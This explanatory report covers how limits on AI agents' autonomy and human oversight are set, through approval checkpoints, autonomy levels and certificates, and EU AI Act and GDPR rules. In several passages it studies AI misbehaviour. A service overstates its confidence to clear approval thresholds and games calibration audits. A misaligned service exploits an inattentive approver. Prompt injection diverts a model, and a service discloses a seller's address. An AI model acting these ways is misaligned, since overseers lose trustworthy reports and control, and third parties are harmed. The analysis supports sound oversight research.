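# How limits on the autonomy of AI services are set, and how people keep control of them

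## What it means to limit an AI service's autonomy

An AI service is an AI system that acts for someone else, for example by buying goods, running code, renewing prescriptions or driving a car. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for and whose authority it uses. An autonomy limit is a stated boundary on what the service may do without a person's review. Legislators, regulators, companies and software engineers set such limits in different ways and have different ideas of the reviewer's role.

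In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI service to reorder its supplies. The service reads stock counts from the storeroom, forecasts what the wards will use, picks a supplier and places the order. It mostly buys gloves, saline and dressings, but it also buys a refrigerated drug that the supplier will not take back after dispatch. One night the service misreads a pack size and prepares an order for 4,000 vials of that drug when the hospital needs 400.

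What happens next depends on several separate decisions. The hospital may let the service order anything from anyone, or only listed items below a certain price. Orders outside that boundary need approval, which could come from a ward manager, a pharmacist or the finance office. That person might see the order before it leaves, while the supplier is packing it, or in a report at the end of the month. A forbidden order could be stopped by a sentence in the service's instructions or by a purchasing system that rejects it. If 4,000 vials arrive anyway, the hospital, the supplier or the company that built the AI system has to pay for the 3,600 extra. The company that built the system is the provider. The hospital, which put it to use, is the deployer as well as the principal.

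A hospital can get one of these right and another badly wrong. A strict price ceiling is of little use if the service can ignore it, and so is a pharmacist's careful review of an order if it happens only on the day of delivery.

### Capability and permission

How much an AI service may do alone is separate from how well it can do the task. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents (the technical name for most AI services of this kind), Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that a model can reason well and have no authority to act, while a weak model can hold broad credentials. They count four parts in any working system: the model, the environment it acts on, the principal (the person or institution that delegates bounded authority to the service), and the "harness" (the surrounding software that supplies tools, memory, credentials and approval steps).

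Much of a service's autonomy therefore depends on the harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats autonomy as a setting that an operator can adjust by task, tool and organisational policy. The hospital can let its service order gloves unattended but only draft orders for the refrigerated drug, using the same model for both.

Capability still matters to the decision, but a high success rate is not enough to settle it. If the service gets each order right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance of *k* correct orders in a row is *p* to the power *k*. At 99 per cent per order and 200 orders a month, the hospital has about a 13 per cent chance of a month without a mistake. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong order does, which tests of the model do not measure. Zhu and Cai cite a benchmark of simulated retail and airline service in which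 consistency over repeated attempts fell well below success on a single attempt. They also warn against reading too much into "time horizons". A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system can complete half the time. It does not measure how long the service can safely run unsupervised in a hospital.

A service can also keep its permissions after the reasons for granting them no longer apply. For example, a service that runs every night keeps its credentials even after the price list, the approved suppliers or the hospital's policy has changed. For this reason, Zhu and Cai want standing authority to come with renewal conditions, budget limits and a way to revoke it.

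*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends graduated autonomy, in which developers use a service's record to decide when to relax approval requirements. If a service orders medical supplies, six months of correct glove orders might well justify dropping the approval requirement for gloves, but they would be poor evidence about a drug it has ordered only twice.

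### When the person steps in

Human control is commonly called "human in the loop", but the phrase is too broad. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three fields: aviation, where the person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential acts; and machine learning, where the person's corrections become training data. Someone who clicks "approve" on a purchase may be doing all three at once.

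A narrower definition is more useful. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts a distinction from Baum and Laux. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce an output without their contribution, and on the loop if they stand outside the normal process but can prevent, change or override its output. In the hospital, the pharmacist is in the loop if an order has to wait when the pharmacist goes home early.

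**Prior approval** means a person must agree before the action happens. The pharmacist sees "4,000 vials" while the order is still a draft, and can prevent all of the harm by refusing it. Waiting for approval delays every order, including the good ones.

Under **monitoring**, often called "human on the loop", the service acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The order has already gone to the supplier, so the pharmacist can prevent the loss only by noticing the order and cancelling it before dispatch. If the supplier packs within ten minutes, the pharmacist has only that long to do both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies a further difficulty, which is that the person watching needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones. A very large order might be an error or might reflect the start of an epidemic.

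**Retrospective review** takes place after actions have taken effect. A buyer who reads last month's orders can no longer stop the order for 4,000 vials, but can return any vials that are returnable and correct the pack size in the database to prevent similar mistakes. Engineers sometimes use "post-execution review" to mean a stage at which the service has finished its work but holds the result until a person has looked at it. That is still prior approval, because the order does not reach the supplier until after the review.

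**Escalation** means that the service stops and passes a case to a person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* lists sensitive data, irreversible operations and confidence below a threshold as typical triggers. Escalation only helps in cases that set off the trigger. A rule that stops any order of more than three times the usual quantity would have stopped the vial order. A rule based on the service's own confidence might not have, because a service can misread a pack size with high confidence.

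All of this depends on when the action becomes irreversible. For gloves that may be weeks after delivery, and for the refrigerated drug it is at dispatch. An approval request that reaches the pharmacist after dispatch may look exactly like an earlier one, with the same button, but it is only a notification and gives the pharmacist no control. Zhu and Cai say nearly the same, and Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, observe that a checkpoint placed after payment "records consent too late". They allow that escalation after an irreversible act can help with incident response, but it cannot replace the earlier checkpoint.

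Most practical schemes mix these forms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends layering them by stakes, with people approving individual actions only above a certain value or where vulnerable people are involved. It adds a more distant form of oversight, "over the loop", in which people set objectives and review aggregate performance. This scales well, but people discover individual harm late. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) separates checkpoints that a designer fixes in advance from reviews that the software requests while running, for instance when costs are mounting. The hospital would want both, because a fixed ceiling of £5,000 per order would not prevent twenty orders of £4,900.

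### What earlier work on automation established

These problems are older than AI services. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examines remotely controlled underwater vehicles, which a person could not steer at every moment, and describes ten levels of automation. At the lowest level the person does the whole job, and at the highest the computer decides, acts, and chooses whether to tell anyone. One of the middle levels is close to prior approval, because the computer acts only if the person approves. The next is close to monitoring, because the computer acts unless the person stops it in time.

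A task has stages, which a single scale does not distinguish. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. The hospital might fully automate the stock count and the forecast, let the service suggest an order, and leave a buyer to send it. Parasuraman and colleagues judge such a design mainly by its effect on the performance of the people involved, and secondarily by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

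*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper mainly about industrial process control, gives the clearest reason to put human performance first. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both. Skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching becomes an inexperienced one, and then has to take over when something unusual is wrong. Operators who must intervene suddenly also lack context, whereas manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

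Bainbridge drew on vigilance research to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It is also contradictory to ask a person to check a computer's decisions in real time when the plant installed the computer because it decides faster and takes more into account. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in operator training.

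The hospital's pharmacist has one advantage over a plant operator, because an order can usually wait an hour. But the pharmacist shares two of the operator's weaknesses, which are related. **Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. After a year of sensible orders, the pharmacist sees an order for 4,000 and assumes that the service has a reason. **Approval fatigue** is the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests pile up, and it can affect even a reviewer who distrusts the machine. By the sixtieth request of the day, the pharmacist is approving orders just to clear the queue. The two weaknesses need different remedies, because fewer requests should reduce fatigue but may do nothing for a reviewer who trusts the service too much.

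Requiring more approvals may not give people more control. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that people approve mechanically when they get too many prompts, but that when there are too few, the prompts come after an irreversible step. It treats the right number as an unsolved research question.

### Institutional and technical means

Some limits are institutional. Laws, licences, contracts and certificates assign duties to people and organisations, establish who is responsible, and set consequences for a breach. Other limits are technical, such as permissions that determine which systems a service can reach, automatic checks on each action, and signed records of who authorised what. Technical limits operate when the service acts and do not depend on anyone fearing a penalty.

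The hospital's purchasing policy may require a pharmacist's signature on every order above £5,000. If that rule exists only as text in the service's instructions, it holds only as long as the model follows it. The model may misread the rule, and a web page or supplier's document can contain wording that diverts the model from its task, an attack called prompt injection. With outside enforcement, software that the model cannot change applies the limit, so the purchasing system rejects any unsigned order above £5,000, whatever the model produces.

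Someone first has to make the rule exact. "Keep the wards stocked" doesn't specify a price ceiling, which suppliers to use, or whether non-returnable goods are allowed. Zhu and Cai want an authorisation layer to turn such requests into named resources, permitted operations, limits on value and time, and conditions for approval. People must also be able to withdraw authority after granting it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that oversight requires a way to revoke permission midway through a job and a point in the software that can halt an action, so a consent screen at the start is not enough.

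Software cannot determine whether £5,000 is the right ceiling, who counts as a pharmacist, or who bears the loss. Shi and DiFranzo write that organisations assign roles, set policies and decide remedies, and that the harness is where those decisions become executable or turn out to be missing. A signed record can prove that the pharmacist's key approved the order at 22:14, but only a contract or a court can make the pharmacist's employer pay for it.

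Public documents describe what AI services can do much more fully than how people can stop or correct them. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers, manuals and frameworks concerning AI agents. Forty clearly described the tools an agent uses to act. Six clearly showed a checkpoint before a consequential action, two showed a way to repair the action's effects, and one showed how a person could challenge the action. The counts are rough because the sample was hand-picked and one person did the main coding, and some controls may not be public.

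### What the parties owe each other

An autonomy limit sets what the service may do, but not what the people and companies around it owe one another. A commitment is a promise by one party (the debtor) to another (the creditor) to bring something about, usually once some condition is met. What the debtor owes need not be money. A counter-commitment is what the creditor promises in return.

The supplier might commit to holding every order for the refrigerated drug for two hours and cancelling it free of charge on request. In return, the hospital might commit to paying for any order that carries its service's valid signature and that nobody has cancelled by then. The pharmacist monitoring the orders would then have two hours to cancel a mistaken one. The agreement also settles who bears the loss on surplus vials. The supplier bears it if it dispatches early, say after twenty minutes, and the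 hospital bears it if it had the full two hours and nobody checked the order.

The hospital and the provider can make similar exchanges. For example, the provider might promise to give notice of any change to the model if the hospital promises to keep a trained buyer on duty. Patients are not party to any of these agreements, yet a patient may go without treatment because the budget was spent on surplus vials. Zhu and Cai argue that people in this position need their own channels for being notified, raising challenges and getting a remedy.

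### Questions for comparing arrangements

A statute on driverless cars and a spending limit in a shopping agent have little in common on the surface. Six questions allow a comparison:

- Who sets the limit? It may be a legislature, a regulator, a provider, a deployer or the individual user, and some of them profit from a looser one.
- What unit does it apply to: a whole system, a type of task, a single action, a sum of money or a period of time?
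- What does the person do, and can that person still prevent the harm at that point?
- What enforces the limit if the service, or the company running it, does not respect it?
- What does each party give in return for the authority it receives, and who bears the loss when something goes wrong?
- How did anyone evaluate the arrangement? A worked example, a simulation, a trial with real users and a record of incidents are very different grounds for trusting it.

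## A proposed scale of autonomy and certificates based on it

A hospital that buys a reordering service from one company and a billing service from another has no common way to describe how closely staff must supervise each. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a scale with five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

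Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs a service to operate without its user's involvement. The developer can therefore choose a service's level of autonomy separately from its capability and the environment it works in. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends largely on a service's tools. For example, a service that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

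The paper illustrates this by describing one service at all five levels, with the same model, tools, computer and request (a question about the economic effects of generative AI). An expense claim works equally well as an example and includes a step that is hard to undo.

### One expense claim at five levels

An employee returns from a work trip with eleven receipts and asks an AI service to prepare and file the expense claim. The service can read the employee's email, convert currencies and write to the company's expenses system. One hotel bill includes an extra night the employee stayed for pleasure, which company policy doesn't cover.

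| User's role | Who plans | Who acts | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | The user, with help on request | The whole workflow |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | Both, in parallel | Editing the service's work or taking it over |
| 3. Consultant | The service, with feedback from the user | The service | Comments, requests for changes, a pause |
| 4. Approver | The service | The service | Approval or refusal of consequential actions |
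| 5. Observer | The service | The service | An activity log and an emergency off-switch |

As operator, the employee decides which receipts to claim, fills in the form and submits it. The service reads out a total or suggests a category. Because the employee handles the hotel bill personally, they will probably notice the extra night. But a suggested category can itself decide a question of judgement, such as whether a dinner counts as client entertainment. Feng and colleagues leave open how a service could reliably detect that it has reached such a question.

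When the employee is a collaborator, the service drafts a list of steps and the two divide the work. For example, the employee handles the client dinner while the service handles the hotel bills. Handovers are risky because the employee may assume that the service checked a bill against company policy when it only copied the total. Users also need time to learn which jobs the service does well.

A consultant no longer edits the claim. The service fills in the form and asks questions along the way, so the result depends on what it asks. If it asks which budget to charge but never whether the whole hotel stay was for work, the extra night stays in the claim. A late answer can also force it to redo earlier steps.

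The service contacts an approver only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. The employee sees a finished claim for £1,284 and a button to approve it. This is prior approval, and it brings approval fatigue. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* adds that a service whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit an inattentive approver to get consent for risky actions. The service also has to recognise which actions are consequential. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), a news report from Singapore, mentions a service that gave a seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge.

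An observer finds the submitted claim in the log. The off-switch stops the service but does not withdraw the claim. According to the essay, the risks of this level may outweigh its benefits in most cases. The exceptions it gives are closed test environments and work so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse.

The "user" is always whoever made the request. Here that is the employee, who gains from the extra night while the employer pays for it. A finance clerk who checked every claim before payment would protect the employer but would not change the service's level on the scale.

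### What a certificate would cover

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also proposes "autonomy certificates", digital documents that would state the highest level at which a particular service may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A third party would issue them: a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the AI model evaluator METR, or a company.

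The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the service and an "autonomy case". This is modelled on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. An autonomy case would argue only that the service behaves at a given level and no higher. The issuer would run private tests, then grant the certificate or ask the developer to revise the service or the case. For the expense service, a level 4 certificate might cover one version of the model, with read access to email and write access to one company's expenses system, and require the employee's approval before each submission.

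A change to the service or its environment could invalidate the certificate. The developer would then repeat the procedure, perhaps faster if the change was minor. Renewal makes sense because a new tool creates new occasions when the service should ask, but it would be a heavy burden for software that changes every week. The essay does not specify who decides that a change is minor. It also does not propose an expiry date, checks after issue or a penalty for a service that exceeds its level, so enforcement would have to come from somewhere else.

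Other services could read the certificate too, which should help developers combine services from different companies. If all the services are at level 1, they wait for someone to assign tasks. If all are at level 5, they may communicate so little that people struggle to steer or audit the combined system. Feng and colleagues expect a mixture of levels, or a group of level 2 collaborators, to work better.

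However, the scale's definition of a user includes other AI systems. If a travel-booking service asks the expense service to file the claim, the booking service becomes the user, and its approval satisfies level 4 although no person has seen the claim. A certificate meant to guarantee human control would have to specify a human approver. It would also provide little evidence of how the combined system behaves. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, warns that tests of individual services cannot predict some of their behaviour when several interact.

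### Measuring a service's level

A certificate issuer would need a way to determine a service's level. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sketches an "assisted evaluation". The tester sets a pass mark and has the service attempt a set of tasks alone. A service that passes is at level 5. If it fails, a standby user gives approvals and refusals in the next round, then advice, with more help each round until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. By contrast, most benchmarks measure only whether a service completes its tasks, and reading its code takes few resources but does not reveal how it interacts with users.

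Suppose the pass mark is 95 correct claims in 100, and the expense service gets 85 right alone, 91 with approvals and 96 with advice. The test rates it at level 3 because it needs advice to pass. But in daily use it might file all 100 claims without asking anyone, including the 15 wrong ones, in which case its developer has built a level 5 service. The measurement was supposed to leave out capability, but the rating depends on how much help the service needs to pass rather than how much it seeks in use.

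A certificate needs different evidence, which must show that the service stops where it should, even when a receipt contains text written to mislead it. The essay presents its test as an early idea, reports no trial of it, and does not say how to choose the tasks or the pass mark.

Some have used the scale without the certificates. Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework, which IMDA updated in June 2026, cites it for four degrees of human involvement, with collaborator and consultant more or less merged. But definitions of the observer, the user's role at level 5, already differ, so a level 5 certificate would mean different things to different readers. Feng and colleagues give the observer only a log and an off-switch, while Singapore's framework also lets the observer audit actions afterwards. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the same five levels and lets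 the observer intervene.

Singapore also has part of what certification would need. AsiaOne reports that in October 2026 a new programme gave its first five firms one-year accreditation to test AI applications. The programme recognises firms for particular testing skills and does not assign levels to services. A testing guide issued at the same time recommends examining a service's actions throughout a task as well as its final output. More may follow. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that the government was reviewing its frameworks in October, and AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports that it was still developing safeguards and standards in November.

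### One level for many actions

A single autonomy level describes the expense service badly. The service can safely read receipts unattended, but a submitted claim is harder to take back, and a change to the bank account for reimbursements could send the money to a thief. A certificate based on a single level would either allow too much autonomy over the bank account or require the employee to approve every currency conversion.

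Level 4 avoids part of this problem because the user can list the actions that need approval, but the label "level 4" then adds little information to that list. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes nearly the same point when it judges that a service that can earn money alone and one that needs a single approval to do so have similar risks.

Safin and Balta let the level of autonomy vary from step to step. A fixed checkpoint lowers a service to about level 4 at that step, while escalation lowers its autonomy only in cases the service cannot handle. They also argue that developers in regulated fields cannot set autonomy and agency independently. With less human involvement, people correct fewer errors, so a highly autonomous service needs narrower powers. Their scale of agency runs from reasoning over supplied text to actions that are hard to undo, and it places a draft claim one level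 below a submitted one. Approval by a person does not make the submission easier to reverse. Safin and Balta use public-sector examples and sketch the trade-off without measurements.

In a case study in Singapore's framework, the business software company Dayos set three limits on a service it built to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos first scored each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review it. For about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, the service proposes a solution and the employee who asked confirms it, and a sample is audited every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, such as failed connections between systems, the service diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the repair. The service does not handle the rest, which include security changes.

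IMDA gives the company's yearly saving on licences ($121,000) but no error rate. Dayos's classification of access requests as fully reversible is also doubtful, because revoking someone's access does not undo what they have already read.

The researchers who met in Singapore in May 2026 recommended graduated autonomy, which would change the limits over time as well. They also want people to match their intervention to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. Utah's agreement on prescription renewals, covered in a later section, applies a similar idea in stages. Graduated autonomy is difficult to apply to rare actions. It takes about 300 correct claims in a row to be reasonably confident that a service gets fewer than 1 in 100 wrong. If the service changes a bank account twice a year, a record of that length would take 150 years, and the provider would have replaced the model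 many times by then.

Outsiders can understand and compare fixed levels of autonomy, and a busy deployer cannot quietly relax them. The levels of driving automation are popular for the same reason. Adjusting autonomy for each action fits the risks better, but it requires many small decisions that outsiders will struggle to check. A certificate could combine the two approaches by setting a limit on autonomy for each class of action, which the deployer could lower but not raise. Someone would still have to turn those limits into rules that software can apply to single actions.

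### Whether a service's confidence can set its level

Adjustment would be easier if a service could report how sure it was. The expense service might file any claim it rated at least 90 per cent likely to be correct and refer the rest to the employee. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on such arrangements.

In their model, a service chooses an action, observes its true probability of success *p*, and reports a confidence *r*. The principal sees *r* but not *p*, and approves with probability *q*(*r*). The service's payoff is:

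*c* × *S*(*r*, *p*) + *a* × *q*(*r*) × *R*

*R* is the value of the task, and *c* and *a* are the weights on accurate reporting and on approval. *S* is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only reporting the true probability maximizes the expected score. One such rule, the Brier score, in effect deducts (*r* − *p*)².

The theorem concerns three goals. A service is fully helpful if it always selects the most valuable action, fully calibrated if *r* equals *p* in every decision, and fully autonomous if the principal approves everything. No service can achieve all three if, on some share of tasks, the most valuable action has a *p* below the approval threshold. On those tasks, a fully helpful and fully calibrated service selects that action and reports its *p*, which is too low for approval.

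With a sharp threshold, any two of the goals can still be met together, although combining calibration with full autonomy also requires a safer action for every such task. If a hotel bill is doubtful, the expense service could refer the claim to the employee, overstate its confidence and file the claim, or leave the bill out.

With the Brier score and a sharp threshold *t*, a service gains by exaggerating whenever *a* × *R* is greater than *c* × (*t* − *p*)², where *a* is the weight on approval, *c* is the weight on accuracy and *p* is the true probability. If the threshold is 0.9, the true probability is 0.7 and *R* is 1, the service gains as soon as the weight on approval exceeds one twenty-fifth of the weight on accuracy. Halving the exaggeration roughly quadruples the number of observations needed to detect it.

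The principal can sometimes compensate by raising the threshold. If the true standard is 0.9 and the weight on approval is 1/400 of the weight on accuracy, a threshold of 0.95 works exactly, because exaggerating that far is worthwhile for services at 0.9 or better but not for weaker ones. This works only if the principal knows the weights and every task has the same value. Once the weight on approval passes 1/100 of the weight on accuracy, even a threshold of 1 lets through some services below the standard.

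The theorem also depends on calibration in each decision, but ordinary audits test calibration only on average. They check, for example, whether about 92 per cent of all claims rated 92 per cent were correct. A service with 99 per cent confidence in half its claims and 85 per cent in the rest could report 92 per cent for all of them. It would pass both the audit and a 90 per cent threshold, and the principal could not tell which claims to check.

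Lovén and colleagues tested the mechanism on three small open models. In the main experiment, Qwen-2.5-7B attempted 100 arithmetic, factual and coding tasks. Software generated up to 32 answers per task, took confidence from the probabilities the model gave its own words, and selected the answer with the highest payoff. A strong reward for clearing the threshold raised the calibration error by 41 per cent. On tasks where the model's accuracy was below a threshold of 0.7, 66 per cent of the selected confidence reports fell between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19 per cent without selection. Because the software selected answers using the payoff formula, the experiment confirms the mechanism but is weak evidence about services in use. Lovén and colleagues point out that common training methods contain no scoring rule, so nothing in them restrains overconfidence.

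They offer two solutions, both of which give up full autonomy. Under enforced commitment, the principal decides in advance which tasks the service may do alone, sends the others to a competent person or system, and prevents dishonest reporting. The proof assumes that this enforcement exists. Under role separation, a separate critic reports the confidence and is rewarded only for accuracy, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. The critic needs information about *p* as good as the acting service's, and the tasks it blocks go undone unless the principal arranges for them to be done.

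In the model with a sharp threshold, a report below the threshold is honest, because the service loses its approval by making it. A report exactly at the threshold may be exaggerated. A principal can therefore let a service's doubts trigger a review, but should want independent evidence before skipping a review because the service reports confidence.

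## The European Union's requirement of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The Act starts from what a system is for, whereas Feng and colleagues' scale starts from how involved the user is. The Act therefore requires oversight of a system that scores loan applicants, even if a bank employee signs every decision, but not of a service that reorders gloves for a hospital, even if nobody checks the orders.

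### Which systems need oversight

The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the classification rules, sets out two ways for an AI system to count as high-risk. One is that the system is a product covered by listed EU safety laws, or a safety component of such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Many medical devices and lifts need this assessment. Road vehicles mostly fall under separate vehicle law.

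The other route is Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only particular uses within each area count. Under essential services, for example, assessing a person's creditworthiness is high-risk but detecting financial fraud is not.

A provider can claim an exemption for a listed use if the system poses no significant risk and does only a limited job, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for someone else's assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself, documents it and registers the system. A provider cannot claim the exemption for a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses automated processing to evaluate things like their finances, reliability or behaviour.

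Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), providers can't escape the rules by adding a person who approves each output. Human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, so it matters only as evidence that the system's own task is minor. The draft also treats linked AI systems, explicitly including agents, as one system if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. A bank could not avoid the Act by having one agent collect an applicant's data, another calculate a score and a third write the refusal.

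### What the overseer must be able to do

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text dated 27 July 2026, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies. A loan officer might need to know that scores are unreliable for people who have just moved to the country.
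- remain aware of the risk of automation bias.
- interpret the output correctly. A score of 41 might be a probability of repayment or a rank among applicants, and the two call for different decisions.
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

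The provider has to enable these abilities only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 doesn't generally specify when the person must step in. Prior approval could satisfy it, and so could monitoring if the person has enough time to act. The duty on automation bias looks the weakest of the five, because a provider might try to meet it with an on-screen warning, and people can still have a bias they know about.

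The rule is much stricter for remote biometric identification, which identifies people, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. Two checkers who each miss one false match in ten would both miss only one in a hundred if their mistakes were independent, but they will probably both miss more than that, because they are looking at the same two similar faces. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are obvious users of this technology, so the exception could cover much of its use.

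### What the deployer must do

An override is useful only if the person overseeing the system is allowed to use it, so the European Commission's *Article 26* places a separate duty on the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the Act. If the deployer uses the system to make or assist decisions about people, it must tell them so.

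Suppose a provider sells a bank a system with a clear display and a working override, and the bank gives it to a junior clerk who needs a manager's permission to reverse a refusal. If the manager is never available, the bank has not done its job, though the provider may have. If the bank instead employs an experienced officer with full authority, but the system shows only a number, the fault is mainly the provider's.

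Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. It sets no minimum time per case and no maximum number of cases per overseer, although both could determine whether the overseer has a real chance of finding a mistake. Providers and deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller firms.

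### The delay and the missing standards

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

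Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider puts a system on the EU market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a provider that sells one copy in 2027 can sell identical copies in 2029 without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. Private deployers have no such deadline, which gives them a reason to keep an old design.

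The two main reasons the legislators gave for the delay were that the technical standards and the national authorities were late. Harmonised standards turn the Act's general requirements into detailed ones, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published.

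The standard on human oversight is still a draft. Public comments on it closed on 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), its entry at DIN, the German standards body. On 27 November the European Ombudsman called for more openness in how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters here because the standards will determine much of what "effective" oversight means.

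Official guidance is late too. The European Commission's guidelines on classification were due by 2 February 2026 but came out only as a draft in May. In September, its *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* still referred to them as a draft. The Digital Omnibus also calls for guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. In the meantime, providers can consult national advice such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, which goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

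Traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether human oversight is effective, a problem raised in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) that even a finished standard will face. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works, but it is harder to confirm that someone will press it at the right moment. Counting overrides is a poor substitute. If a system refuses 1,000 loan applicants, 40 of them wrongly, and an officer reverses 30 of the refusals at random, on average only about one of those reversals will correct a mistake. The bank's records would still show 30 interventions, which would make the oversight look effective.

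### When a human decision is only nominal

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has limited automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

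A company could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "confirm" on every result and saying that a human decided. The EU's data protection authorities rejected this tactic in guidelines they revised in 2018. They said the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA what her score was based on. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. On that view, Article 22 might not make either company answerable for the score, because SCHUFA did not make the decision and a person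 at the lender did.

The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The judges wanted to close a gap in protection, since the lender often can't explain a score that someone else calculated. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply, so it is unclear whether it covers a score that counts for perhaps half of the lender's decision.

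### A refused loan under both laws

In January 2028 a nurse asks a bank for a loan of €8,000. The bank uses an AI service, bought from a software company, that reads the application, gets a credit score from an agency and drafts a decision. The agency has wrongly attached a previous tenant's unpaid phone bill to the nurse's record. The score is low, so the service drafts a refusal, which a loan officer confirms after 20 seconds. The officer confirms 99 of every 100 refusals the service drafts.

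Under the GDPR, the refusal affects the nurse significantly, and the bank has probably made a solely automated decision, because the officer's confirmation looks like a token gesture. The agency may have made one as well, because the bank relied so heavily on its score. Each needs an exception to the rule against such decisions. The bank can argue that automation is necessary for the loan contract, though it would have to show why. The agency has no contract with the nurse, so it probably needs her explicit consent or a law that authorises scoring.

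If the bank relies on the contract exception, the nurse can contest the refusal, explain that the phone bill belongs to someone else, and insist that a person look at the case. This retrospective review may still get the nurse a loan, but the nurse has to start it, which requires knowing that something is wrong.

If the officer had read the whole file and had real power to approve the loan, the decision would not have been solely automated, and Article 22 would not have applied to the bank. The nurse would then have had a proper review before the refusal, but no right under Article 22 to another one afterwards.

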